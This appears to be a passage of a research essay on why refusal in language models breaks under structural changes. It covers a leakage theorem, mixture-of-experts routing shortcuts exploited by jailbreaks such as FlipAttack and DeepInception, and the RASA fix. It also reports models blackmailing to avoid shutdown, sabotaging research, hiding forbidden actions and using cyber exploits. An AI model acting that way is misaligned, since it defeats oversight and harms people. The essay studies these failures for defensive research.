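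The main result splits this direction exactly into contributions from different parts of the network:

$$R_Y(X) = S_{\text{norm}} + S_{\text{attn}} + S_{\text{MLP}} + S_{\text{res}} + S_{T}.$$

The first four terms come from normalization, attention, the MLPs and the residual connections, each summed over all layers. They measure leakage, which occurs when a module mixes something else into the information about harm. The last term comes from the output, where the choice between answering and refusing may depend directly on something other than harm.

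For example, suppose a module receives a value $h$ for harm and a value $s$ for tone, and outputs $h+s$ and $s$. If refusal depends on the first output plus half of the second, the total is

$$(h+s) + 0.5\,s = h + 1.5\,s.$$

Of the unwanted 1.5, the module's leakage accounts for 1 and the output for 0.5.

Training can adjust the large weight matrices in attention and the MLPs, but it has much less control over normalization and residual connections. RMSNorm divides a vector by its overall size, so a change in tone also rescales the value for harm. Residual connections have no weights of their own, and their leakage disappears only if the harm-related part of the refusal gradient fits the harm directions in both the module's input and its output. The output term disappears only if $Y$ lies entirely within the harm directions that reach the end of the network. Where a condition like this fails,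 the contribution is nonzero for nearly every input in the region.

These contributions can still cancel. In the example, if an MLP subtracted $1.5\,s$, refusal would depend on harm alone. Under the theory, the attention and MLP layers therefore have to remove the other contributions, which they can do by offsetting them, blocking them, or changing the surrounding vectors so that the contributions become zero.

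The same layers must also produce good answers to harmless requests, which creates the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Let $E_\Theta$ be the combined effect of these layers on the unwanted sensitivity when the model has weights $\Theta$. Removing the sensitivity completely requires $E_\Theta = E_h$ on harmful inputs, and preserving good answers requires $E_\Theta = E_b$ on harmless ones. By the theorem, no single set of weights can meet both requirements unless $E_h$ and $E_b$ are the same function.

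The proof uses a property of analytic functions, which are very smooth. If two of them agree on a small region, they agree throughout any connected domain containing it. For instance, a polynomial that equals $2x$ between 0 and 1 must equal $2x$ everywhere, so it can't equal $x^2$ between 5 and 6.

However, a polynomial can come arbitrarily close to meeting both requirements. The theorem rules out only perfect removal, and the paper acknowledges that reducing the sensitivity below some threshold may be enough in practice. It also doesn't prove that $E_h$ and $E_b$ differ in any real model. The requirement for harmless inputs seems too strict, because many different internal computations could produce the good replies that a useful model needs to give.

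The theory also depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| At each harmful input, a subspace contains every small change that affects the harmful meaning | The theory can't separate unwanted sensitivity from a proper response to meaning |
| The computation is analytic across a connected region that contains both harmful and harmless inputs | The requirement on harmful inputs doesn't carry over to harmless ones, so the trade-off doesn't follow |
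| First-order effects, measured by the gradient, are enough | A larger change could affect meaning or refusal in ways the gradient doesn't show |

The subspace is the hardest of these to check. The researchers had no independent measure of harmful meaning, so they instead used the model's own refusal gradient on the plain request, which made the refusal-escape direction zero there by construction. The local analysis also doesn't closely match real prompts, because people change text by whole tokens, and most small changes to a token's vector don't correspond to any text.

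The theory is more useful for measuring reliance than for proving it unavoidable. The paper recommends training models to reduce this sensitivity around harmful inputs, particularly the part that comes from the output, but does not settle whether this would make refusal more robust. The last step of the proof would also apply to any sufficiently smooth network, so it gives no reason to expect that replacing the transformer would help.

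### Fixes that may not carry over

A fix aimed at one structure can only help models that have it, and developers change their architectures often. Mistral and Llama are similar models, but deleting the BOS token removes the attention sink only in Mistral, so a defense built on that token could work in one and fail in the other. Diffusion language models generate text in a different order, although they keep a form of shallow alignment.

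In ordinary models, the MLPs store much of the refusal behavior. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in each layer with many separate ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A small change in the input can abruptly switch which experts the router picks, so the smoothness assumption behind the trade-off theorem holds only among inputs that are sent to the same experts.

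*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model look safe by training the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse. The experts that would have answered remain unchanged, so a request that reaches them by another route could still get a harmful answer.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned OLMoE, a small model with 64 experts per layer. They then made it process each prompt using the routes the original model had chosen. They did the same with a model trained by their own method, RASA. The table shows the share of harmless replies to three kinds of disguised request.

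| Requests | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the old routes erased between half and three quarters of the safety gained from ordinary fine-tuning. Since the text of the requests stayed the same, this is good evidence that the model relied on its new routing. The remaining gain shows that training had also changed some of the experts.

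The comparison with RASA is uneven because restoring the original routes changed the RASA model much less. Its routing had stayed close to the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning shifted the routing five to nine times as much. The test also combines new experts with an old router, a pairing neither model was trained with, and it measures only harmlessness, so some of the drop could come from general damage to the model.

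RASA first looks for experts that are more active when a disguised request succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, the difference is

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{disguised, answered}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain, refused}).$$

An expert that is active for 30% of the disguised requests and 10% of the plain ones has a difference in activation rate of 0.2. RASA alternates between two steps. In the first, it freezes the router, which then can't send the requests to other experts, and trains the experts with the largest differences to refuse. In the second, it freezes the experts and trains the router to treat disguised requests like plain ones.

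The choice of experts evidently matters. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' original weights, the share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of random experts left it at 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. Side effects were moderate. Training on all three kinds of request raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusals of harmless but alarming prompts from 5% to 24%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised them to at least 50%.

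The routing shortcut appeared in all three mixture-of-experts models that the researchers studied, which had between 8 and 128 experts per layer, and RASA worked in all three. But the researchers chose RASA's settings by trial and error, and they warn that new models may need different ones. They have not tested RASA on the largest mixture-of-experts models, and its router step can't be applied to models without a router.

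In OLMoE, between 86% and 96% of the experts that RASA selected for repair were in the first four of 16 layers, whereas Zong and colleagues found that layers 8–11 mattered most in the ordinary models they studied. These results aren't directly comparable, because RASA tends to select experts where routing varies most from one batch of requests to the next. Still, a developer who applied the rule "train the middle layers" to OLMoE would have missed nearly all the experts that RASA repaired.

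An architecture-aware method could still be worthwhile even if it needs adjusting for each new model, because developers already repeat safety training for every model and know its architecture before they begin. The test for the problem is also easier to reuse on new architectures than any particular fix, since changing a structure and checking whether the model still refuses makes sense for a router as much as for a chat template.

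### Changing what the model learns

The alternative is to leave the architecture alone and improve the training data. The best evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools.

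Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of it behaving well in about 10,000 situations similar to the tests reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on new replies in which the model also discussed its values and its reasons for acting well reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

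Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did equally well with only 3 million tokens, although it looked much less like the tests. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. Data quality mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why).

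In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, its behavior in the tests improved faster, even though the tools were never useful in those chats. Good conduct evidently depended partly on two incidental features, the AI's name and the format of the prompt. More varied data reduced the dependence on format without any change to the architecture.

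These results are strong evidence that reasons and variety help a model generalize, but they don't show where in the network the behavior arises or whether it would survive a change in the chat template. The tests also cover a model's own misconduct as an agent, and avoiding that may work differently from refusing a user's harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence across model sizes and don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

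Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways. Some had used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and some had tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into finding the causes of such incidents. The incidents show that misconduct isn't confined to fictional tests, though they don't by themselves show how well alignment training generalizes.

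Kutasov and colleagues report limits to how well training generalizes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models did in very different situations. The improved training reduced the problem but did not remove it, since Claude Opus 4.5, which received that training, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

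It is also unsafe to judge either approach by behavior alone. Lindsey is concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from their output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. A refusal score could likewise improve while the old route to a harmful answer remains, as that route partly did in OLMoE.

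The two approaches may be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on written reasoning changed which parts of the network had the most effect on refusal, so changing the data can also change what refusal relies on. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same models.

### A convincing test

In a fair comparison, researchers would give four copies of the same base model different safety training: ordinary refusals, ordinary refusals with an architecture-aware method, refusals with reasons, and refusals with both reasons and the architecture-aware method. All four would use the same requests and about the same amount of computation. The researchers would repeat this with an ordinary transformer, a mixture-of-experts model and a model without softmax attention, because success in one family is weak evidence of success in the others.

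Each model would also learn a control behavior that depends on meaning but has nothing to do with safety, such as answering in French whenever the request is about cooking. The researchers would then change one structure at a time and leave the request alone. They could replace the closing template with plain text, shift the position numbers, or restore the original routes. The quantity of interest is how much more refusal suffers than the control does:

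$$\text{excess loss} = (\text{refusal before} - \text{refusal after}) - (\text{control before} - \text{control after}).$$

If changing the template's closing text lowered refusal of harmful requests from 95% to 60%, but lowered French replies to cooking questions only from 95% to 90%, refusal would have fallen 30 points more and would depend especially on the template. If both fell by 35 points, the template would matter for any learned behavior of this kind. Accuracy on ordinary questions would show whether the change had damaged the model in general.

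To test the endless-patching argument directly, at least one of the changes should be a kind that none of the training methods prepared the model for. If an architecture-aware method reduced the excess loss only for the structure it targeted, the argument would look right. If it also reduced the excess loss from the unfamiliar change in all three families, the method would have made refusal depend more on the request itself. If training on reasons did just as well, developers would have little need to take the architecture into account.
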